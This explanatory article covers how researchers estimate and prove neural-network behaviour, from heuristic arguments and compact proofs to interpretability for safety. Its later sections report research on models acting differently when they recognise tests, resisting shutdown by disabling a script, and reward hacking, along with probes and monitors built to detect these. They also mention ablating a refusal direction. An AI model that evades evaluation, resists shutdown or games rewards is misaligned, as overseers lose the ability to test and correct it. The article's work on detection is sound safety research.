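A researcher who only wants to know how often a network gets the right answer may be able to estimate this from the averages, spreads and correlations of its heuristics' contributions, without listing or counting the heuristics. Similarly, Fisher's model gives the bell-shaped distribution of heights without identifying individual genes.

### A hundred small contributions

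Suppose 100 heuristics contribute to the right answer's lead over its closest rival. Across typical prompts, each adds 0.01 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so any one of them hurts almost as often as it helps. Averages always add, so the average lead is 1. The spread of the lead depends on how the contributions vary together:

variance of the lead = 100 · 0.1² + 9,900 · ρ · 0.1²

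Here ρ is the correlation between any two contributions, and 9,900 is the number of ordered pairs. If the contributions are independent, ρ is 0 and the lead has a standard deviation of 1. If we treat its distribution as a bell curve, the lead is negative, and the model wrong, on about 16% of prompts. If ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation is 3.3 and the model is wrong on about 38% of prompts. A correlation of 0.1 is easy to overlook in any single pair, because each contribution accounts for only 1% of the other's variance.

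If we know only that each contribution can fall as low as −0.3, the best lower bound on the lead that holds for every prompt is −30. The network may never come close to that, but we have to allow for it in a formal proof until we rule it out.

### Presuming independence

The 16% figure depends on assuming, without proof, that the correlations are zero. Christiano, Neyman and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, want to turn this step into a general method. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), they propose treating two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, then adjusting the estimate for that reason. In the example, pointing out the correlation changes the estimate from 16% to 38%.

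They call this kind of reasoning, which arrives at a best guess without a proof, a heuristic argument. "Heuristic" here describes the argument rather than the rules inside a network, so a heuristic argument can be about a network that contains no such rules.

Mathematicians already reason like this informally. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but 1/10 is the natural guess when nobody knows of a pattern. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites a 1971 argument by Erdős and Ulam for Fermat's last theorem, which states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is above 2. A simple version treats *n*th powers as randomly scattered among the whole numbers, becoming rarer as the numbers grow. As larger numbers are included, the expected number of solutions grows without limit for squares, grows very slowly for cubes, and stays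 finite for fourth powers and above. The guess for cubes is wrong, because no solution exists, for algebraic reasons. A heuristic argument has to be open to this sort of correction, which a valid proof never needs.

These arguments are easy to abuse because they are open to correction. Someone who points out only the correlations that raise an estimate can push it as high as they like. Christiano and colleagues therefore posed the open problem of finding an algorithm that accepts sound arguments of this kind and isn't misled by spurious ones.

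### Passing averages through a layer

In a neural network, the method starts with the averages and covariances of the inputs and works out those of each layer in turn. Suppose a layer computes *z* = *Wx* + *b* and then applies a ReLU. If the inputs have averages *m* and covariance matrix *C*, then

average of *z* = *Wm* + *b*

covariance of *z* = *WCW*ᵀ

These formulas are exact. The ReLU step requires an approximation, which treats each neuron's input as normally distributed. If that input has average μ and standard deviation σ, the neuron's average output is

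E[ReLU(*z*)] = μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. A similar formula gives the variance of the output. Both formulas date back at least to a 1999 paper by Frey and Hinton.

Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is the sum of 100 contributions and has a mean of 1. If the contributions are independent, the input's standard deviation is 1 and the average output is 1.08. If they have correlations of 0.1, the standard deviation is 3.3 and the average output is 1.88. The ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a wider spread raises the average output. Applying the ReLU to the mean input would give 1 in both cases.

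The next layer also needs the covariance between each pair of outputs. To a first approximation, this is

Cov(outputᵢ, outputⱼ) ≈ Φ(μᵢ/σᵢ) · Φ(μⱼ/σⱼ) · Cov(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)

Each Φ is the share of inputs on which its neuron is active, so two neurons that are each active 84% of the time pass on about 71% of their covariance. The full formula adds terms with second and higher powers of the covariance. These terms are small in wide networks with random weights, because the covariance between two different neurons typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* as the width *n* grows.

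A neuron's input is not exactly normal, because it is a sum of lopsided ReLU outputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) corrects for this using cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the average and the covariance. The third cumulant measures skewness, including skewness shared among several neurons. For a normal distribution, the third and all higher cumulants are zero. The basic version of the method uses on the order of *nᴷ* numbers to track cumulants up to order *K*. In wide networks, its squared error fell roughly as 1/*nᴷ*.

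### Competing with random sampling

The obvious alternative is to run the network on *N* random inputs and average the outputs. Sampling is hard to beat because its expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by *N*, however complicated the network is.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that every network has an explanation, based on its structure and roughly as long as the network or shorter, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. This conjecture is called the "matching sampling principle". The explanation may be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, because only the algorithm has to use it.

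The algorithm must also be mechanistic, a term the centre has not formally defined. Roughly, it has to deduce the answer from the network's structure and can't generalize from examples. Suppose a network's output looks like 0 on average, but turns out to be 1 on all 100 inputs checked. Sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for the pattern would count those 100 inputs as 1 and keep its estimate of 0 for all the others.

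Wu and colleagues tested their method on MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs, using about 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. At a width of 256 neurons, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight layers, they started to become less efficient than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the method often takes longer to run than sampling because the team made little effort to optimize the code.

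Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, so the bound depends on depth relative to width. The results of a public contest for better estimators fit this conjecture. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) that its methods break down as depth grows. The contest's first main round used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best entries tended to be variations on sampling, as the organizers report in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

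*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, explains why. Propagating only averages and covariances gave a squared error about 40 times that of plain sampling. An error in a neuron's estimated average passes to the next layer at almost full size, so errors accumulate over the 32 layers. The gain from third-order cumulants fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32.

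For the second round, the organizers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, which lowered the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64. *Everything we tried*, by the contestant 504aldo, describes a method based on third-order cumulants that scored about 200 times better than pure sampling. Each ReLU layer adds some skewness, which later layers carry forward. Omitting the skewness from even one earlier layer made the final error about four times as large, so the method had to track a contribution from every layer.

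### Outputs too rare to sample

Sampling fails when an event is so rare that it never turns up. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. *Competing with sampling* uses this example to show the value of knowing the structure, since about 3 million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, while observing a catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸. But the estimate assumes independence. If one unusual kind of input triggers all three conditions, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

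In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared several estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated inputs by choosing each token at random from a fixed distribution, such as one of Spanish words or pieces of Python code. The rare event was a particular token receiving the highest logit. They used 4.3 billion runs to find tokens for which the probability of this was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then gave each estimator a budget of 65,536 runs.

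Two of the estimators use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If *p* is the original distribution and *q* the new one, each success counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), so a success on an input that *q* makes 1,000 times more common counts as a thousandth. One version uses gradients to raise the probability of tokens that help produce the event, treating each position separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs with a high target logit, so it can find tokens that produce the event only in combination.

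The other two estimators do not need to find an input that causes the event. Quadratic logit decomposition records the final residual stream on random inputs and splits each vector into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this gives 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. The other estimator, the simplest, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

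Both importance-sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen estimate, which is about what plain sampling would give with this budget. Importance sampling with independent positions did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more there. Wu and Hilton rescaled each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them, so the ranking reflects how well the methods separate more likely tokens from less likely ones more than how accurate their raw estimates are.

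Importance sampling still has to find an input that causes the event, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a random-looking 256-bit string. Finding an input that gives a chosen string is computationally infeasible, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that string's probability. Their experiments covered only inputs made of independent tokens and events of a single output token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches for rare events among a trained transformer's activations instead of its inputs, because text is discrete and hard to adjust gradually.

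Cumulants estimated the probabilities of rare events well in random networks. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that the average output became the probability that a neuron's input exceeds 3. Third-order cumulants estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error under 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. That many samples would usually include no such event.

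### How much an explanation explains

An accurate estimate may come from a good explanation or from luck. The Alignment Research Center separates the two with surprise accounting, which measures an explanation in bits. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, and

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts each feature of the network that the explanation relies on and that could have been different. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be if we knew only the explanation.

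The centre illustrates this with a logic circuit that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. A final OR gate joins the circuit's top and bottom halves.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106 | 107 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91 | 107 |
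| The bottom half is the exact negation of the top half | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so noting that the gate is an OR takes one bit and removes more than half of the surprise. The NOT gates do follow a pattern, but describing that pattern alone takes about as many bits as it saves. It becomes useful only when combined with the pattern in the other gates, because the two together show that the output must always be TRUE.

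An explanation counts as complete when its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the network. In a long list of heuristics, stating each rule adds bits to this total, so the rule has to reduce the surprise of the network's outputs by more than that. If a network has memorized its answers and no explanation has a lower total than a lookup table, the lookup table is good enough.

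### Trained networks with a few hundred parameters

Cumulant methods work on random networks because the activations are close to normal, so the lowest-order corrections matter most. Training can make particular high-order corrections important, and there are far too many to track them all. The Alignment Research Center compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the explanation after each training step, recording which corrections now matter. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the same hope in terms of detecting structure as it appears during training and turning it into advice for the estimator. The centre has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained.

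The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, shows how far the methods are from this goal. The models the centre has studied longest take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of the three networks it describes has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input. The inputs divide into six regions, and the network is a linear function within each. Checking the regions one by one gives an estimated error rate of 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to do as well. The explanation is about 40 bits long, and 22 of those bits come from two pairs of coefficients that match to within one part in 2,048. The centre considers this a full understanding, since training probably had to make those coefficients match.

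The same approach would not work for a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a model with 32 parameters that takes three numbers as input, researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, and they think they more or less understand the model.

The next model they studied closely has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what several of its 16 neurons do. One neuron approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest one, and another stores how far the latest number exceeds it, so their sum is the largest number so far. Other neurons store the largest number when one earlier number is left out. Using this idea, the researchers built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time but needs 22 neurons.

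The researchers could not use these findings to estimate the trained model's accuracy well. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that they could not interpret, and the small errors in each approximate description grow as the neurons become more complex. The researchers write that matching random sampling on this model would be a major research breakthrough.

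## Worst-case guarantees

An accurate estimate of average behaviour doesn't guarantee anything about a particular input. The arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B keeps 96% of the model's performance on average, but on any one problem the neurons it leaves out could all push towards the same wrong answer, and ruling this out requires a proof.

### Why the bound outgrows the error

Suppose an explanation leaves out *n* contributions to a logit, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and we know only that each lies between −ε and ε. Their total can't exceed

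|*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ| ≤ |*x*₁| + … + |*x*ₙ| ≤ *n*ε

and it reaches *n*ε when every contribution is at its limit and all have the same sign. To find the typical size, square the total:

(Σᵢ *x*ᵢ)² = Σᵢ *x*ᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ

Suppose *n* contributions, each at most ε in size, average zero and vary independently from input to input. The product of any two different contributions then also averages zero, so the average squared total is just the average sum of the squared contributions, which is at most *n*ε². The typical size of the total is therefore at most √*n* · ε. With 10,000 contributions of up to 0.01 each, the total is typically no more than 1, but the worst-case bound is 100. A proof of a worst-case guarantee can't use the smaller figure unless it shows that no input makes the contributions add up instead of mostly cancelling.

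A long tail widens the gap between the typical error and the worst case. Suppose that in the earlier invented network of 10,000 components, where the component ranked *r* contributes in proportion to 1/*r*, each contribution can have either sign. If we keep the top 100, the rest typically add up to about a tenth of the largest contribution, but they could add up to 4.6 times the largest. To guarantee that the ignored components don't outweigh the largest one, we have to keep about 3,700. If the contributions shrink like 1/*r*² instead, keeping one is enough.

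### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

A proof can also use what researchers know about a network's mechanism. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP, and they differ only in their random seed. They get 99.92% of sequences right on average.

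For each model, the researchers wanted to prove that it answers correctly on at least a share *b* of all 16.8 million possible sequences. Such a theorem is about average accuracy, but it is certain because the proof accounts for every sequence. A proof consists of a program that calculates *b* from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that the program never overestimates the accuracy, whatever the weights. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The longest proof runs the model on every sequence.

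Shorter proofs use the head's mechanism. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output. Because the output depends on a weighted average of what the head copies from each position, Gross and colleagues proved that it is enough to check simpler sequences, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For the sequence 5, 60, 12, 30, the program checks sequences made from 60, 30 and 5 and sequences made from 60, 30 and 12. It therefore works through triples of numbers instead of sets of four.

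Still shorter proofs work through pairs, finding the worst case for each part of the calculation separately and adding the worst cases together. This can make the guarantee much weaker. Suppose one part contributes *y* and another contributes −*y*, where *y* lies between −5 and 5. The total is always 0, but the separate worst cases add up to −10. The researchers reduce this problem by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the worst cases, which gives exactly 0 in this example.

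| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Triples | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs, without moving averages | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Pairs, with simplified attention and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with the cheapest bounds on what the simplification drops | 2 million | 28.3% |

The last two proofs save few operations in a model this small, but the savings grow with the model's size. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs gave looser bounds. They also left fewer free parameters unexplained, which supports the view that a short proof requires understanding the mechanism. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a test for any causal explanation, because the bound's tightness measures the explanation's accuracy and the proof's length measures its simplicity.

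### How leftover weights ruin the bound

The simplified attention relies on a strong pattern in the table of attention scores, in which larger numbers get more attention whatever the last number is. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. But the table is the product of four matrices, and removing the main patterns from each matrix leaves a remainder that looks like noise.

In the most closely studied model, the product of the leftovers changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. The scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the leftovers are nearly harmless. However, computing this bound requires multiplying out the matrices, which a short proof has to avoid. The table shows the bounds guaranteed by methods that need less computation.

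| Method | Bound on the change | Equivalent in steps between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out two halves and add the worst cases where they join | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| Multiply the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 | 6 |
| Add the worst cases at every join | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

The last bound is useless because 0 and 63 are only 63 steps apart. The third method shows how the errors compound. The four leftover matrices can stretch a vector by factors of up to about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30. Their product actually stretches a vector by at most 7.6, because the direction one matrix stretches most is not the one the next stretches most. Without examining the directions, we have to assume they match. If the bound for each of ten layers in a deeper network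 were too loose by a factor of 4, the final bound would be about a million times too loose.

Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't compound. If so, better interpretability would not shorten this part of the proof.

### Modular addition and group operations

The transformers in that experiment have no MLPs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, tackled the MLP of a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 59. They found that its neurons approximate an integral, with one integral for each frequency *k*:

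∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a*+*b*)/2 + φ)] · cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

The integral runs over a full circle and is largest when *c* is the right answer. Each neuron acts as one rectangle under the curve. Its activation helps set the rectangle's height, and its weights set the width.

This picture bounds the error for every *a*, *b* and *c* without running the model on any of them. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so at any position a rectangle's height is wrong by at most twice the distance to the point where the neuron samples the curve. Adding these errors takes time proportional to the number of neurons. The resulting bound is 48% to 70% of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error is 3% to 5%. Much of the gap arises because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues could not calculate this cancellation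 efficiently. The bound applies to the MLP's calculation, not the model's accuracy, and covers only the nonlinear half of the ReLU, since the other half is linear and easy to describe exactly.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) certified network accuracy. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier papers had explained such networks in different ways.

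The proof uses an explanation of the network to build an idealized copy. It then calculates how far the correct answer's logit is above the others in the copy, and the most that the real network's logits can differ from the copy's. The real network must be right on every input where the correct answer's lead is larger than this maximum difference. The copy is symmetrical enough that a single run gives this lead for every input.

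The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.2 seconds for checking every input. It certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but nothing for about half. The researchers examined those failures and found that many of these networks lacked part of the structure their explanation described. One of the earlier explanations certified 0% for every network.

Ablations and similar interventions had not exposed the weakness of that earlier explanation. Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network where the explanation could not be true, and the results still supported it. A tight bound is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than a successful intervention. A bound of 0% is only weak evidence against one, because the researchers may have turned a partly correct explanation into a proof that gives a looser bound than necessary.

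### Circuits that hold throughout a region

Proofs that cover every possible input have so far been limited to tiny networks. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) studied larger image classifiers by restricting their proofs to small neighbourhoods around particular images. They took standard networks from the annual competition for neural-network verification software and searched for circuits that stay within a set logit difference of the whole network at every point in those neighbourhoods.

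Verification programs normally check one network at a time, so the researchers joined the network and a copy of the circuit into a single network with a shared input. The program then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than the limit. The search starts from the whole network, tries removing one component at a time, and keeps each removal only if the proof still succeeds. The components are neurons for handwritten digits (MNIST) and convolutional filters for the other datasets.

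The usual approach tests the same limit on sample images. The researchers built 100 circuits with each approach and checked how many held throughout their neighbourhoods.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold | Size, sampled | Size, proved | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.3 s | 612 s |
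| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.1 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

In this test, where components outside the circuit output zero, all the proved circuits hold, and they need at most about three more components on average. In another test, those components can take any values they would take on images in a region, and the circuit has to stay faithful on the chosen images for all of those values. Between 33% and 63% of circuits built by ablating to zero or to an average passed this second test.

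A stricter test of this kind also helps with redundancy. If a circuit has to pass both tests, and the range of values for the ignored components is wide enough, adding a component cannot break a faithful circuit, so a search that removes components one at a time ends at a circuit that contains no smaller faithful circuit. Under ordinary tests, the same search can stop too early, at a circuit where removing any one component breaks the behaviour but removing two at once does not.

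The method can also prove that a behaviour needs at least some number of components. If removing a set of components breaks the behaviour, every faithful circuit must include at least one of them. Collecting many such sets gives a lower bound on circuit size, and some of the circuits the search found were exactly that size.

These guarantees compare a circuit with its network, so a circuit can be provably faithful to a network that misclassifies the image. They also don't cover images outside the chosen neighbourhoods. The researchers acknowledge that current verification software can't handle state-of-the-art models.

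### What a finite number of experiments can certify

Researchers can still run experiments on language models with several billion parameters and state the chance that their conclusion is wrong. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He and colleagues worked out which claims about a mechanism such experiments can settle and how many trials they need. A certificate is a rule for deciding whether to assert a claim, such as "at most three attention heads suffice", that asserts a false claim with probability at most α, usually 5%.

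The number of trials depends on *D*\*, the information that one trial gives, on average, to tell the real mechanism apart from the most similar mechanism for which the claim is false. If *D*\* is zero, no number of trials can certify the claim. This is why input–output trials could not separate their network with feedback loops from the simple chain. Otherwise, the average number of trials is at least

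log(1/α) / *D*\*

With α at 5% and 0.01 units of information per trial, that makes about 300 trials.

He and colleagues applied this to seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on the Mary-and-John task, recall of capital cities and multiple-choice questions. In each trial they drew a random pair of prompts with different answers and patched the outputs of a few heads from one prompt into the other. The trial succeeded if the model switched to the answer of the prompt the outputs came from. They registered 223 claims of the form "at most *k* heads are enough for a success rate above this threshold", and predicted a range for the number of trials each would need. They certified 220 of the claims, using between 32 and 45,000 trials. The number of trials fell within the predicted range for 89%.

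Certifying that no smaller set of heads is enough takes far more trials, because the experiments have to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000 trials. Where the experiments certified both that a set is enough and that no smaller set is, the size of the circuit is known exactly. At a success rate of 90%, for example, recalling a capital takes two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in the models from the same family with 0.5 and 3 billion.

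The usual practice of measuring a circuit on a batch of prompts and accepting the result is much less reliable. It produced claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts, and 16% of the time with 2,000.

The researchers also certified that, in five safety-trained models, removing one direction from the residual stream stops refusals on more than 90% of harmful requests. This took only 120 to 200 trials per model. On a set of 572 harmful requests, removing the direction lowered the refusal rate from 65–91% to at most 1.4%.

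All these certificates concern prompts drawn at random from a stated collection. A certified success rate above 90% allows the swap to fail on nearly one pair in ten, and it doesn't identify which pairs. Someone who chooses prompts deliberately could use only pairs on which the swap fails.

### Options for a network with a long tail

Researchers have applied only one of these methods, statistical certificates, to large language models. A long tail of heuristics doesn't make these certificates harder to obtain. If a behaviour never fails in *N* random trials, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3/*N* of such inputs. But certifying a failure rate below one in a billion would take about 3 billion trials without a failure, and rare-output estimates, which need fewer trials, are less certain. Statistical certificates suit a model whose users resemble the people who wrote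 the test prompts, but they give little protection against someone searching for a failure.

A proof can still give certainty if it covers only inputs close to a given one. Within that small neighbourhood, each ignored component can change only slightly, so the worst-case total change stays small even when there are many components. This works well when the inputs that matter are known in advance and vary in limited ways, such as noisy camera images. It is less useful for language models, because it isn't clear which sentences should count as close to each other, and a harmful prompt may look nothing like the ones anyone checked.

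Training networks to have shorter tails would reduce the number of terms in the bound. Gross and colleagues found indirect support for this among their 151 models. For proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter when a model's attention table was closer to a single pattern. Wu and colleagues found that some of the networks they could not certify had also learned the task less well and had larger weights, so clean structure doesn't have to reduce performance, at least in small networks. But both groups compared networks that differed by chance, rather than training networks to be easier to prove things about. Weight-sparse transformers are the nearest attempt at a larger scale, but they need far more computation than ordinary ones.

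The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, thinks provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable in the long term and argues for giving them up. A proof has to account for every way that parts of the network might interact, including interactions that play no role in the behaviour. For example, to prove that one neuron detects curves because an earlier one does, researchers would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal. Proving that structure is absent is hard even in pure mathematics, for example in the digits of π. Circuit researchers normally assume no such neuron exists until somebody finds one, and the centre's heuristic arguments would rest on the same provisional assumption.

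The centre tried this on one of the transformers that find the largest of four numbers. The argument roughly follows the proof that checks triples, but it approximates the leftover errors instead of bounding them. The resulting estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds from any of the shorter proofs.

Treating the leftovers as random is risky because they may have structure nobody has noticed. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the leftover matrices with random numbers, the largest change in the attention scores was about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real leftovers gave 1.85, so treating them as random would have underestimated their effect by about 30%. That error is harmless here and tiny compared with a bound of 2,732, but the method doesn't limit how large such errors can be in another network. Gross and colleagues suggest typical-case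 estimates as a possible way to avoid the compounding errors.

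## What incomplete explanations can do for safety

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never do something harmful, but much safety work doesn't require such a proof. Developers also want to catch harmful behaviour as it happens, find out why it happened, and know what a round of training will do to a model. An explanation can leave out more of the long tail for some of these tasks than for others.

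| Task | What the explanation has to supply | Can it leave out the long tail? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling out a hidden behaviour | Evidence that no input triggers it | No, because any omitted component could be responsible |
| Noticing the behaviour as it happens | A signal that is present whenever the behaviour is | Yes, if the signal is reliable |
| Finding the cause after an incident | The factors that made the difference in runs that already happened | Usually, unless many small effects tipped the outcome together |
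| Predicting the effect of training | The parts that training will strengthen or weaken | Only partly, because a part that matters little now may grow |

Suppose a few components make a model misbehave on one prompt in a million and do nothing on the others. Leaving them out of a circuit changes its average faithfulness by roughly a millionth, so any method that ranks components by average effect will discard them. Someone who wants to rule out the behaviour has to account for everything the method discarded, including the error nodes in an attribution graph, whose contents are unknown. Finding a hidden behaviour is much easier than ruling one out, because it takes only one good lead.

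### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why the company's interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Superposition had proved hard to undo, especially across layers. Sparse dictionaries left an error that showed no sign of going away, and self-repair made ablation results hard to interpret. Networks built to be interpretable showed no sign of becoming efficient enough to compete with the most capable models. Those models also increasingly work over many turns and call outside tools, so explaining one pass through the network covers only a small part of what they do.

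The team thinks part of a network's structure is legible and reveals the main causes of what the network does. It describes the rest as a long tail of "messy and arcane" heuristics that still affect the network's performance. It says interpretability researchers have had their successes with the legible part and made little progress on the tail. The team is willing to ignore the messy heuristics or put bounds on them.

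It recommends choosing a task with a measurable result and trying the simplest methods first. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model scored 0% for misaligned behaviour, but only because it had become good at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers used the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts as a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which took years to develop, did no better than this direction.

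The researchers understood very little of what Sonnet 4.5 was computing, but they still exposed behaviour that the ordinary tests had missed. The true rate may be higher than 8%, since the subtraction only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests. The direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened here but treats it as a confounder to check for. The result also depended on the choice of direction, because subtracting several others stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave more often.

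A second example used no internal measurements. In an experiment where models solved maths problems, some disabled a script that would have shut them down before they finished. The DeepMind team read the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's own models, and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. Palisade, a research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialize in programming, still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same fix. DeepMind guesses that a model trained heavily on code may be drawn to anything that looks like a coding puzzle. The explanation of Gemini's behaviour was correct, but it missed a cause that mattered in the Codex models.

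The team also reports that, contrary to its prediction, classifiers built from a few interpretable features mostly did not hold up better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data.

### Monitoring and investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 18 months, mainly monitoring models for misbehaviour that their output doesn't reveal and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

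One reason to monitor a model's activations is that its written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads activations doesn't depend on what the model writes.

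Such a monitor can be very simple. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studies models that earn their reward by a shortcut, such as copying a remembered solution, instead of doing the task as intended. It compares average activations over simple, artificial code examples to find a direction that accompanies this behaviour, then builds probes, which are small classifiers that read activations, to detect it. This required no explanation of how the models find their shortcuts. The probes caught cases that a language model reading the written reasoning had missed, and they generalised well beyond their training data.

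Reward hacking is also easy to monitor because it is so common. Across three open models and three benchmarks, Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. If a behaviour instead occurred once in a million runs, and a probe raised a false alarm on one run in a thousand, investigators would face about 1,000 false alarms for every real case. A probe also covers only the behaviour its makers thought of.

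Tools that turn activations into text are less restricted. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation vector in words and the other to rebuild the vector from the description alone. During Anthropic's checks of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions showed cases where the model treated a prompt as a test without saying so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents did better with this tool than without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. That is a harder test than an earlier exercise in which researchers looked for a hidden goal. Google DeepMind points out that the training data in that exercise included some obviously suspicious documents,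 so part of the job was searching the data cleverly.

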